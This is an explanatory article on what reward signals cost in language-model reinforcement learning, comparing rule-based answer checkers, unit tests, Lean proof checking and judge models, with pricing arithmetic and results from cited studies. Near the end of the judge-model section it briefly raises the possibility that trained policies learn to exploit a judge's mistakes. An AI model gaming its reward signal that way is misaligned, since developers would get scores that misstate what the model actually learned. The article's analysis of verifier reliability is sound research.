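# What reward signals cost in language-model training: program checks, judge models and human labels

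## What is being paid for when a model's answer is scored?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* contrasts this with memorising one right answer per example. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and it used to take a small share of the computing. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath it. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used or reserved for one hour.) By 2026, Lambert writes, a single experimental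 run in research on scaling the method could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

A score can come from a program check, a judge model or a person. A program check is code that computes the score with no human judgement at run time. It compares the final answer with a stored one, runs unit tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. A judge model is a second language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. The developer often gives it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one task, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. People supply preference labels by reading two or more answers to the same prompt and picking the best one.

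Program checks, judge models and human labels differ sharply in price, but scoring is only part of the cost. A computer first has to generate the answer, and often someone has to write tests or a rubric before the answer can be scored.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A rollout is one attempt by the policy at a task, from prompt to final answer, including any tool use.

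A training step begins with the policy generating a group of rollouts for each prompt. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traced an image-understanding job during the development of a production model, where the group size was 16. Next, the system scores every rollout. Around the same time, it usually runs the text back through the policy and through a reference model, a frozen copy from before training, to get probabilities needed for the update.

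A score means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced, uses the other rollouts in the group. For rollout i with score rᵢ, in a group of size G, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts get the right answer and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25, the correct rollouts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the group is uninformative: comparing its members teaches the policy nothing.

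An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from a value function, an extra copy of the model that predicts the score. GRPO drops that copy, which saves memory. Lambert notes that GRPO also tends to use far more rollouts per prompt, because the advantage depends entirely on how each rollout compares with the others for the same prompt. Generating these extra rollouts offsets part of the savings from the update.

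During the update, the software raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. It also limits how far one batch can change the policy. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch and then sample new rollouts. The cycle lasts minutes, though Zhou and colleagues saw steps that took more than an hour. The next cycle needs new scores because the changed policy writes new answers.

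### Scoring every rollout, or buying labels once

A training step with 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt needs 1,024 scores before it can update the policy, and the next step needs 1,024 more for new answers. A program check or a judge model can provide these scores directly, but people can't score answers fast enough to avoid leaving a cluster of processors idle.

Human labels therefore usually enter training through a reward model. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers, fine-tune a language model on them until it gives any answer a single number, and then use it to score rollouts inside the training step. Lambert traces the standard version of this recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The reward model imperfectly approximates people's judgement, but they only have to label the comparisons once, and each later score takes one pass through the model.

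Developers can also skip the rollouts and train on the labelled pairs offline. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, relative to the gap under the reference model. The policy generates no answers during training, so the run needs no environment or reward model.

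In offline training, the preference labels may miss the policy's current mistakes because the answers being compared come from an earlier model or a different one. Lambert reports that offline methods did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers still use them widely because they are simple. With either method, the preference labels can come from people or a judge model, and in most of the popular datasets for offline training they come from a judge model.

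### The ledger

One sum covers all the arrangements that score fresh rollouts. The cost of a scored rollout is

**L·p + e + c + F/(G·K) + u**

| Term | What the money buys |
|---|---|
| L·p | Generation: the number of tokens L times the price per token p |
| e | Environment time: the sandbox, search service or other tools that the policy uses |
| c | The score: running the check, calling the judge model or paying for the label |
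| F/(G·K) | Preparation: F is the one-off cost of making the task scorable, G the group size, K the number of times training uses the task |
| u | The policy update, with the extra passes that it requires |

The term c is the marginal cost of scoring, the amount that one more rollout adds. A reward model needs a different entry, because the developer has bought the labels in advance:

c = (label bill) / (rollouts scored) + (one pass of the reward model)

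Suppose a set of labels costs $50,000. Spread over 100,000 rollouts it adds 50 cents to each, and over a million it adds 5 cents. The people did the same work in both cases. (The computing that trains the reward model is also a one-off, and can go into the same numerator.)

Thinking Machines, a company that sells training by the token, lists its prices in *Models & Pricing*. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it charges $0.195 per million tokens for reading input, $0.60 for writing output and $0.44 for training. In the mathematics task that Zhou and colleagues measured, the average rollout had about 127 tokens of input and 9,839 of output. At those rates, generating the rollout costs 0.59 cents and training on it costs 0.44 cents. The total is a little over one cent per rollout, or 16.5 cents for a group of 16, even if scoring is free.

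A rollout's cost depends on the task's input and output lengths. The same researchers' video-understanding task averaged 3,123 input tokens and only 167 output tokens, which would cost about 0.2 cents at the same rates. A hypothetical half-cent judge call would raise the cost of the maths rollout by about half and more than triple that of the video rollout. These figures are only illustrative, since the token counts come from other models and Qwen3-8B does not take video.

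Tools add to the cost in two ways. Some run locally, but many are remote services that charge for use, and Zhou and colleagues describe those charges as considerable. The policy also has to read whatever the tool returns, which they saw reach 20,000 to 30,000 tokens in extreme cases, so an expensive tool call can raise L as well as e.

Preparation cost per rollout depends more than any other term on how the developer uses the tasks. An $8 rubric adds 50 cents to each of 16 rollouts if training uses the task once, and 5 cents if it uses the task ten times. Large runs may not reuse tasks much. For one of the models in *RL in the Wild*, training could stop before completing one pass through the dataset, so the money spent preparing the tasks it never reached had no benefit in that run. But developing a recipe takes many runs, which Lambert estimates easily use 10 to 100 times the compute of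 the final few. A task that appears once per run may still serve dozens of experiments, while the developer has to pay for generation, environment time, scoring and updates again in each one.

OpenAI's invoices group the same items differently. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets a rate of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and that rate covers rollouts, scoring, updates and any validation. A program check adds only its running time to the bill. A judge model adds its running time and also its tokens, which OpenAI charges for on a separate line at ordinary rates. OpenAI warns that grading with a reasoning model may take ten times as long as grading with a simpler one. The invoice does not include the customer's own spending on tests and rubrics. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, and existing customers can start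 jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a user quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum.

### Dollars, GPU-hours, tokens and elapsed time

These costs can be measured in any of four units, and the ranking of the options can depend on which unit is used. For example, counting GPU-hours leaves out human labour, and counting tokens leaves out the cost of running a test suite, however long the tests take.

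Adding processors can raise elapsed time and GPU-hours by very different amounts. In a search task, Zhou and colleagues found that doubling the GPUs from 64 to 128 lengthened the rollout stage from 492 to 586 seconds, because the processors spent more time exchanging data. Elapsed time rose by about a fifth, while GPU-hours more than doubled, from 8.8 to 20.8.

GPU-hours can also fall while the amount of training stays the same. The same team ran 80 training steps of a small model on 16 GPUs. The run took 52 hours and 14 minutes when every step waited for fresh rollouts. It took 33 hours and 50 minutes when rollouts could lag up to eight versions behind the policy, which let generation and updating overlap, and accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks stayed within 1.5 points. This cut the total from about 836 GPU-hours to 541, a saving that a price per token would not show.

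Elapsed time also matters, separately from the amount of computing, because a team can't act on a result until it arrives. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Earlier in the same project, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers at four settings used about 37,000 GPU-hours but finished in 36 hours, because the team ran the four jobs side by side on 256 GPUs each. The reinforcement learning used three times the computing and took fourteen times as long. Lambert, who reports these figures, describes the extra training as a burden more in time than in compute.

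The cost also depends on the unit the seller charges for. Under an hourly rate, a run costs less if it finishes sooner. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests, without testing it, that larger batches on more GPUs might therefore lower the bill at OpenAI. With a price per token, the same change would save nothing.

### API price and hardware cost

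An API price is what a company charges for access to a model over the internet, including its margin. Hardware cost is what it takes to rent or own the machines. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that Thinking Machines' service costs roughly two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. He was writing on the blog of Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison, so the figure is rough. The service also trains only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), so its price doesn't reliably indicate the cost of updating a whole model.

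Part of the gap reflects the risk OpenAI takes on. It does not charge for time in the queue, for loading the model, or for work lost to a crash on its side. In the company's example, a job fails after three hours of training and loses the last hour, so the customer pays for two hours, while a team with its own cluster would pay for all three. The final reinforcement learning runs for the first Olmo 3 Think 32B spanned about five days, at least one of which was lost to stability problems.

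On a team's own hardware, then, p is a result and not a listed price:

p = (price per GPU-hour × GPUs reserved × hours held) / tokens produced

Idle time is not listed separately here because it already raises p by adding hours without adding tokens. A reserved GPU costs the same whether it works or waits, since nobody else can use it. Waiting is common. In a 32-GPU job that Zhou and colleagues monitored, one GPU had dropped to zero utilisation late in the rollout stage while another was still working on a long answer.

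Slow scoring can also add to the cost of training by leaving GPUs idle. Suppose 256 GPUs, the number used in one production job, rent for $2 an hour each and sit idle for one minute per step while the last unit tests finish. The wait costs about $8.50 per step, even if the tests themselves cost a fraction of a cent. Software that overlaps scoring with other work can prevent some or all of this idle time.

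The update term u varies on real hardware, but customers who pay a fixed price per token don't see this. In the image-understanding job, the training stage processed between 0.8 and 341 tokens per GPU per second. The fast case had sequences of about 31,000 tokens. The slow one had sequences of 435, too little work to cover the time the processors spent communicating. A million tokens would take 0.8 GPU-hours at the fast speed and 347 at the slow one. These are extremes from single small batches, and a run's average lies somewhere between them.

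## What does it cost to check an answer with a program?

Program checks run mostly on ordinary processor cores, which rent for cents per hour, while the policy runs on GPUs, which rent for dollars per hour. If a core costs $0.04 per hour, a check that keeps it busy for one second costs about $0.00001. Generating a long maths rollout and training on it costs about one cent at Thinking Machines' prices, nearly a thousand times as much.

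A check stays this cheap only if the program needs just the finished answer. Some checks need a container that stays open while the policy works on its task, and others use language models to prepare the program's input.

### Matching an answer with a reference

Answer matching suits tasks with a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. The checker goes through four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. The prompt usually tells the policy to put this inside a LaTeX box, so that the program can find it.
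2. It normalises the text, for example by removing extra spaces, currency signs and units.
3. It tests whether the answer and the reference are equivalent. If the texts differ, the checker may compare them as numbers, within a tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two formulas are equal.
4. It enforces a time limit. Algebra software can run for a very long time on a strange expression, so the checker stops the comparison after a fixed period and records a failure.

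Researchers rarely time the checks separately, but one training run gives an upper limit on how long they take. For a baseline in *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths questions with stored reference answers. Each training step scored 1,024 rollouts and took about 100 seconds, including generation and the model update. Even if the checks had run one at a time and filled the entire step, each would have taken less than a tenth of a second.

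More seriously, answer matching can reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 because the reference was written as 448/15625, which is the same number.

Several teams have measured how often this happens. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that a widely used maths checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of scoring errors. The percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators.

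| Source | Answers counted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | All 500 answers to a maths benchmark | 10.4% |
| Gupta and Joshi | Correct maths answers | 7% to 14%, on average |
| Gupta and Joshi | Correct answers to general science questions | 42% to 65% |
| Xu and colleagues | Maths answers that the checker had rejected | 38.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | All rollouts in a maths training run | About 20% |

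The 38.5% is a share of the answers the checker rejected, not of all answers. Two language models independently judged 87,000 of the 226,000 rejected answers to be correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and found only one mistake. The 20% may be high for ordinary data, because Xu and colleagues chose questions with low measured pass rates for that run, which probably picked out many questions that the checker handles badly.

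Words in the answer caused the most trouble, followed by formatting and notation. One reference answer was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the model answered "stopped". Another was 6.46, and the model answered 84/13 days, which is more exact.

Developers can prevent some of these errors without paying for more computing. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Loosening the rules can also make a checker accept wrong answers. The audit found one that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

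A developer may also need to repeat the measurement during a project. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often when the policy is stronger.

### Sending the rejected answers to a small model

The usual fix is to keep the rules and add a small judge model that compares the answer with the reference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. It reads the question, the reference and the policy's final answer, and returns "True" or "False". The training software calls it only after the rules reject an answer.

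The small model's repairs added about 6% to the time of each training step. The whole run took 18.71 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so the repairs took about one hour, or 8.5 GPU-hours if the small model used no other machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $17. With 5,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and 12 passes through the data, the run would have produced 480,000 rollouts, so the repairs cost about $0.00004 per rollout.

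The model adds little training time only when it writes almost nothing. When the same team tried a version that wrote an analysis before its verdict, the run took 53.73 hours, 35 hours longer than the original, and the policy was about as accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that another combination of rules and a model, tested by Huang and colleagues, added 25.7% to training time.

Adding a model also creates more chances to accept a wrong answer. Rules for maths rarely accept wrong answers. According to the survey, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. When Cai and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model on their 500 answers, it wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. Calling the model only after the rules reject an answer keeps the correct answers that the rules accepted, but the model can still approve a wrong answer that the rules had rejected. Gupta and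 Joshi point out that the rate at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model accepts wrong answers has not been reported.

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they are precise and complete, and combining them with a model elsewhere. For the science questions in the table, where rules rejected about half of the correct answers, adding a model seems worth using 6% or even 25% more resources per step. It may not be worthwhile for questions with plain numerical answers.

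### Running unit tests

To score a program, the training software has to run it. It first starts a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can't damage anything else. The sandbox needs the right language, libraries and files. Developers usually install most of these in advance and save the result as an image, so they don't have to be reinstalled for each program. The software then copies in the code the policy wrote, runs the tests under a time limit, collects the results, and deletes or resets the sandbox.

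At $0.04 per core-hour, ten seconds of tests on one core cost about $0.0001. Testing 1,024 rollouts costs 11 cents.

The number of cores also determines how long the GPUs sit idle, which costs about 14 cents per second for the cluster of 256 GPUs in the earlier example. If 1,024 cores run all the tests at the same time, the GPUs are idle for ten seconds, which costs $1.42. If one core runs the tests one after another, they take almost three hours and waste more than $1,400 of GPU time, although the core itself still costs 11 cents. A single program stuck in an endless loop can also delay the whole batch until that program reaches the time limit.

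Unlike answer matching, unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers its fault. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. Additional tests cost money to write and take time to run. If a ten-second suite grew 80-fold and its running time grew in proportion, scoring one rollout would cost 0.9 cents, almost as much as generating and training on the maths rollout.

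### Keeping a container open for an agent

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many turns before there is anything to test, and its sandbox container has to stay open throughout. A four-core container costs about $0.05 for a 20-minute episode, or 480 times as much as the ten-second test run. For a group of 16 rollouts, the containers cost $0.85.

Scoring accounts for very little of this cost. If the final tests take one minute on all four cores, they cost about 0.3 of the 5.3 cents. The rest pays for environment time (the term e in the cost of a scored rollout), and the cores are idle for much of that time while the policy generates its next command.

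Some of the time also goes to starting the container and passing commands to it. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) compared these delays across four types of system: single containers, cloud virtual machines, hosted sandboxes, and containers under Kubernetes, which schedules containers across many machines. All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

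The team ran the same fixed commands on each system and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the heaviest workload, the system copied a Python project from the internet, inspected its code, applied a patch and ran tests. The experiments used no language model, and the measurements exclude reward computation.

For the lightest workload, the hosted sandbox started more than 100 times as fast as the virtual machine. For the heaviest, the gap shrank to a factor of about 1.9 because the work itself took up more of the time. A sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. A million such sequences would take 6,495 and 11,811 worker-hours, respectively.

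The study gives no dollar prices, but if each worker uses one core at $0.04 per hour, the difference of 5,316 hours comes to only about $213, or 0.02 cents per sequence. A faster system may also cost more per hour, and a price 1.8 times as high would cancel the saving.

The delay costs more if it leaves GPUs idle. Suppose each training step contains 1,024 of these sequences in parallel and finishes 19 seconds later on the slow system. If the GPUs did no other work during the delay, the idle time on the same cluster would cost $2.70 per step, or about $2,650 over the million sequences.

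Daytona published a benchmark comparing its system with other products, using containers with one core and one gigabyte of memory. A bug-fixing sequence of 50 actions took 12.9 seconds on Daytona's system and 14.1 on Docker, free container software, running on a single machine. It took 20.1 seconds on Kubernetes, 30.5 on Amazon's virtual machines and 161.5 on Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers without managing servers. Daytona had an interest in the result, but its lead over plain Docker was only 1.2 seconds. As Daytona notes, Docker on one machine doesn't show how a large cluster would perform. The company also concedes that these delays matter less when environments stay open for a long time or when GPUs already limit training speed.

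These tests also provide little evidence about failures in production. Graviet and colleagues cite records in which resetting containers took up most of the rollout time during such failures. The causes included slow downloads of container images and competition for the network.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, and Lean is one of the best-known systems for this. If the policy writes its proof in Lean, the software runs Lean on it and records whether the proof is accepted, much as it would run a unit test. Checking a proof that kept one core busy for a minute would cost $0.0007.

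Most maths questions are in ordinary language, however, and most policies answer them in ordinary language. JURY-RL, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, uses Lean on such questions so that training doesn't need reference answers. Getting from the question to a proof takes several stages:

1. The policy writes eight answers to the question, and the software selects the most common one.
2. A model with 32 billion parameters translates the question and this answer into a formal statement. It produces up to eight candidates.
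3. A second model of the same size checks whether the translation matches the original.
4. A third 32-billion-parameter model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them. The process stops at the first valid proof.

If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts that gave the selected answer get a score of 1 and the others get 0. Otherwise, a fallback rule assigns the scores and slightly penalises the most common answer. Only one answer per question goes through these stages, so 128 verifications are enough to score 1,024 rollouts.

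Even so, verification took up most of a training step early in the run. Generation and the update took about 100 seconds, and the Lean stages added about 200. A 72-billion-parameter judge model, scoring the same 128 selected answers, added about 80. The eight training GPUs wait during the Lean stages, which at $2 per GPU-hour wastes about 90 cents per step, or just under 0.1 cents per rollout. Any additional machines running the three verification models would add to this cost.

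The language models probably take up almost all of the 200 seconds. Chen and colleagues don't time Lean separately, but they report token counts and speeds from a test on 500 questions. The proof-writing model averaged 5,858 tokens per response at a speed equivalent to 103 tokens per second on one A100, and the reported time was 324 seconds. That is long enough for 5.7 responses of average length, which is plausible for a process that can make 16 attempts and stops when one succeeds, so writing proofs could account for the entire time. The same arithmetic reproduces the judge model's reported time of 290 seconds, from four votes of 464 tokens each at 6.39 tokens per second.

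Repeated proof attempts account for much of the checking time. The system confirmed about 30% of the correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16. Raising the limit to 64 attempts doubled the reported time, from 324 to 656 seconds, and improved accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1%.

Verification takes less time per step later in training because the software stores each result and reuses it when the same question and answer come up again. The team trained on 7,500 questions for six passes, or about 350 steps, with 9.8 hours of work besides verification. Verification added between 3.3 hours, if the stored results covered everything after the first pass, and 19.5 hours, if every step took the full 200 seconds to verify.

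The additional time made the score more reliable than the judge model's. Of the answers that the Lean stages accepted in the training set, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. The judge accepted more of the correct answers, at 96.1% compared with 88.0% for the Lean stages. Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a bad translation can still lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

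### When a program check is nearly free

A check can reasonably be called "nearly free" if it costs less than a tenth as much as generating the rollout and training on it. At $0.04 per core-hour, that allows about 90 core-seconds for a maths rollout that costs one cent, and about 18 for a short video-understanding rollout that costs 0.2 cents. Answer matching easily meets this standard, and so do short test suites, as long as someone has already written the reference answers or tests.

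An agent's container uses 4,800 core-seconds in 20 minutes, far over either limit. Agents also tend to generate many more tokens, so the container may still be a modest share of the total cost, but five cents per rollout is enough to budget for separately.

The limit on core-seconds assumes that the GPUs have other work to do while the checks run. The cluster of 256 GPUs costs as much per hour as 12,800 cores, so it is usually worth renting enough cores to run every check in a batch at once, even if most of them are idle for the rest of the step.

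A check that uses a language model can still be cheap. The small model in *TinyV* added a tiny fraction of a cent because it returned one word and ran only on rejected answers. In JURY-RL, a much larger model wrote thousands of tokens for each attempt at a proof. A developer should estimate the cost of a check like JURY-RL's from its tokens and GPU time, just as for rollouts.

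## What does a call to a judge model cost?

Developers turn to a judge model when no program can tell whether an answer is good, as with medical advice or legal analysis. Most of them reach the judge through an API, which usually charges one price for the tokens the judge reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. The price of scoring one rollout is

**c = n · (t_in·p_in + t_out·p_out)**

Here n is the number of calls per rollout, t_in and t_out are the numbers of input and output tokens per call, and p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token.

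Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured these quantities on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with a rubric for each one. Their sample averaged 11.6 criteria per task. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, marked one criterion per call, so it needed 11.6 calls per answer. Each call averaged about 1,723 tokens of input and 115 of output. The recorded price fits rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens:

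11.6 × (1,723 × $5 + 115 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.133

Three quarters of that cost is for input, because the judge model processes the instructions, the conversation and the policy's answer again for every criterion, but outputs only a short explanation and a verdict.

| Judge | Calls per answer | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 19,991 | 1,330 | $133.20 |
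| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 16,022 | 1,071 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 75 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 91 | $0.45 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 5,522 | 635 | $0.08 |

The last three are open models, which anyone can download and run, and they marked up to three criteria per call. Opus 4.6 cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but used only 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the gap comes from the price per token. The two lowest prices are the least certain. For GPT oss 20B, the cost based on the team's price list was about three times what the provider billed, and the Gemma 4 26B figure uses a list price because the provider didn't report a price.

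### What changes the price of a call

Putting several criteria into one call reduces input tokens, because the judge reads the conversation fewer times. With three criteria per call and low reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 used roughly 7,900 tokens per answer instead of 21,300. That was 1.44 times as many as Gemma 4 26B used. Almost all of Opus's tokens were input, so at the same rates the price per answer would fall from 13 cents to about 4. In a separate test, Opus's verdicts with these settings matched its one-at-a-time verdicts on 95.5% of criteria.

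A model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it reasons at length. Judging one set of answers cost $1.06 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.86 with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Haiku wrote 147,000 tokens and Sonnet only about 2,300. Qwen3.5 397B, an open model, wrote 459,000 tokens and cost $1.56, more than Opus 4.6 at $1.43. All four ran at the "low" reasoning setting, which evidently produces different amounts of reasoning in different models. Haiku wrote more than Sonnet but agreed with the reference verdicts less often, on 82.7% of criteria compared with 91.8%.

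Many API companies offer a discount, called prompt caching, on input that their servers have recently processed and stored. It only works if two calls begin with the same text, so Plesner and colleagues put the instructions, the conversation and the answer first and the criteria last. Suppose that 1,600 of the 1,723 input tokens in each Opus call are the same for every criterion, and that stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The price per answer would drop from 13.3 cents to about 5.7. But the server has to process the first call before it can reuse anything, so a developer who sends all the calls at once may lose the discount. Calls about different rollouts in the same group share less text than calls about the same rollout, since each rollout contains a different answer.

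Some calls fail and have to run again. If a call fails with probability f and the software makes up to three attempts, the expected number of calls is 1 + f + f², or 1.24 when a fifth of calls fail. Some judges fail much more often. One 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model still produced no usable verdict on 21.8% of criteria after three attempts.

The price also rises during training if the policy's answers get longer. In the same team's runs on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, the average answer grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. With 11.6 calls per answer at Opus's input price, an extra 2,500 tokens per answer would add 14.5 cents, more than doubling the price of a HealthBench verdict. If the judge read the whole rubric in one call, the extra tokens would add only 1.3 cents. A developer who estimates the bill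 from the untrained model's answers may budget far too little.

### The judge's bill beside the GPU bill

A full HealthBench run had 100 steps of 120 prompts each, with 8 rollouts per prompt, or 96,000 rollouts in total. At the measured prices, scoring them would cost about $12,800 with Opus 4.6, $9,600 with GPT-5.5, $74 with Gemma 4 31B, $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $8 with GPT oss 20B. With three criteria per call, Opus would cost about $3,800.

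Plesner and colleagues suggest that cheap judges could save tens of thousands of dollars per run. At the measured prices, they would save about $12,700 on HealthBench, so saving tens of thousands would require longer answers or more rollouts.

GPU use is harder to establish because the published figures don't match. The team lists approximate "GPU-hours" per run as 12 for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 18 for the 4-billion one and 24 for the 8-billion one. The results include 46 completed runs, 27 of them with the largest policy, which would add up to at most 924 GPU-hours. But the team also reports a total of 1,415 node-hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 11,300 GPU-hours. Completed runs would then account for only 8% of the total.

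The numbers make more sense if the 12, 18 and 24 are node-hours. Completed runs would then be 65% of the total, leaving the rest for failed or repeated runs. On this reading, one run with the largest policy reserved 192 GPU-hours, which cost $384 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Judging with Opus would then cost 33 times as much as the GPUs, or ten times as much in the cheaper mode. Gemma 4 26B would add 11% to the GPU cost, and GPT oss 20B would add 2%. If the listed figures are GPU-hours, the GPUs cost only $48, and the Gemma judge costs nearly as much. Opus would be by far the largest cost under either reading.

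### Whether the cheap judges worked

These savings only matter if the policy still learns. Plesner and colleagues tested 52 models as judges and selected 12 to use as judges in training. They had Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the finished policies, and averaged their scores. The table shows these averages on a mix of ordinary and hard HealthBench tasks, where 1 is a perfect score. Agreement is the average share of criteria on which the training judge gave the same verdict as these three models.

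| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Gemma 4 26B did about as well as Grok 4.20, which cost ten times as much in the initial test of judges. It also did better than GPT oss 20B with all three policies, although GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often. On this mix, GPT oss 20B, the $8 judge, left the two smaller policies slightly worse than they were without training, though it improved them on the hard tasks alone.

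With the largest policy, training on the mixed tasks achieved 46% of the available improvement when GPT oss 20B was the judge and 99% when Gemma 4 26B was. The better judge costs about $35 more per run, which is little compared with losing half the benefit of $384 of GPU time. On the legal and financial questions, however, the two judges produced equally good policies, so the more expensive judge had no advantage.

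Two judges failed badly. The smallest policy's average answer fell from 808 tokens to about one when it was trained with LFM2 24B. This judge agreed with the references only about half the time, so an agreement test would have ruled it out. The same test would have been less likely to catch Qwen3 8B, which agreed on 76% of criteria, close to Gemma 4 26B's rate. Yet all three policies trained with Qwen3 8B ended up far below their starting scores, and the team hasn't found the cause. A short trial run might have exposed the problem before the developer paid for a full one.

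The frontier models are also an imperfect standard. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on only 84.4% of criteria, slightly less than Gemma 4 31B's average agreement with the three frontier models. Two human experts found no errors in the 50 Opus verdicts they reviewed, but that is a small sample.

Plesner and colleagues didn't train any policy with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, because grading with them cost too much. The experiments therefore show that some cheap judges work well, but they don't rule out that the $12,800 judge would have done better. The team also chose Gemma 4 26B as its recommended judge after seeing the training results. It didn't run controlled repeats with different random seeds, so a gap of one or two hundredths could be luck. All the policies came from one model family and had at most 8 billion parameters, and the team did not specifically test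 whether the policies had learned to exploit the judges' mistakes.

### One rating for the whole rubric

A judge can also read the whole rubric at once and return a single rating. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used this format to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. Each run had 6,400 rollouts and took 8 H100-hours, or $16 at $2 per hour.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the API bill was $18.42, or 0.29 cents per rollout, so judging cost slightly more than the GPUs. Combining two cheaper judges cost $4.46 ($0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and $3.47 for DeepSeek V3.1).

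The team's way of combining the two judges, called RaRE, works as follows:

1. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5. The software also reads the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible digits, and uses them to calculate an expected rating E and a variance.
2. Each judge gets a weight of 1/(1 + variance), so a judge that hesitates between ratings counts for less. The score is the weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5.
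3. If the ratings differ by more than a set limit, the software replaces the score with the average of the other rollouts in the group, so the policy learns nothing from that rollout.

| Training judge | Judge bill | Score, graded by GPT-4o-mini | Score, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $18.42 | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about $0.99 | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | about $3.47 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
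| Both cheaper judges, with RaRE | $4.46 | 36.4 | 35.5 |

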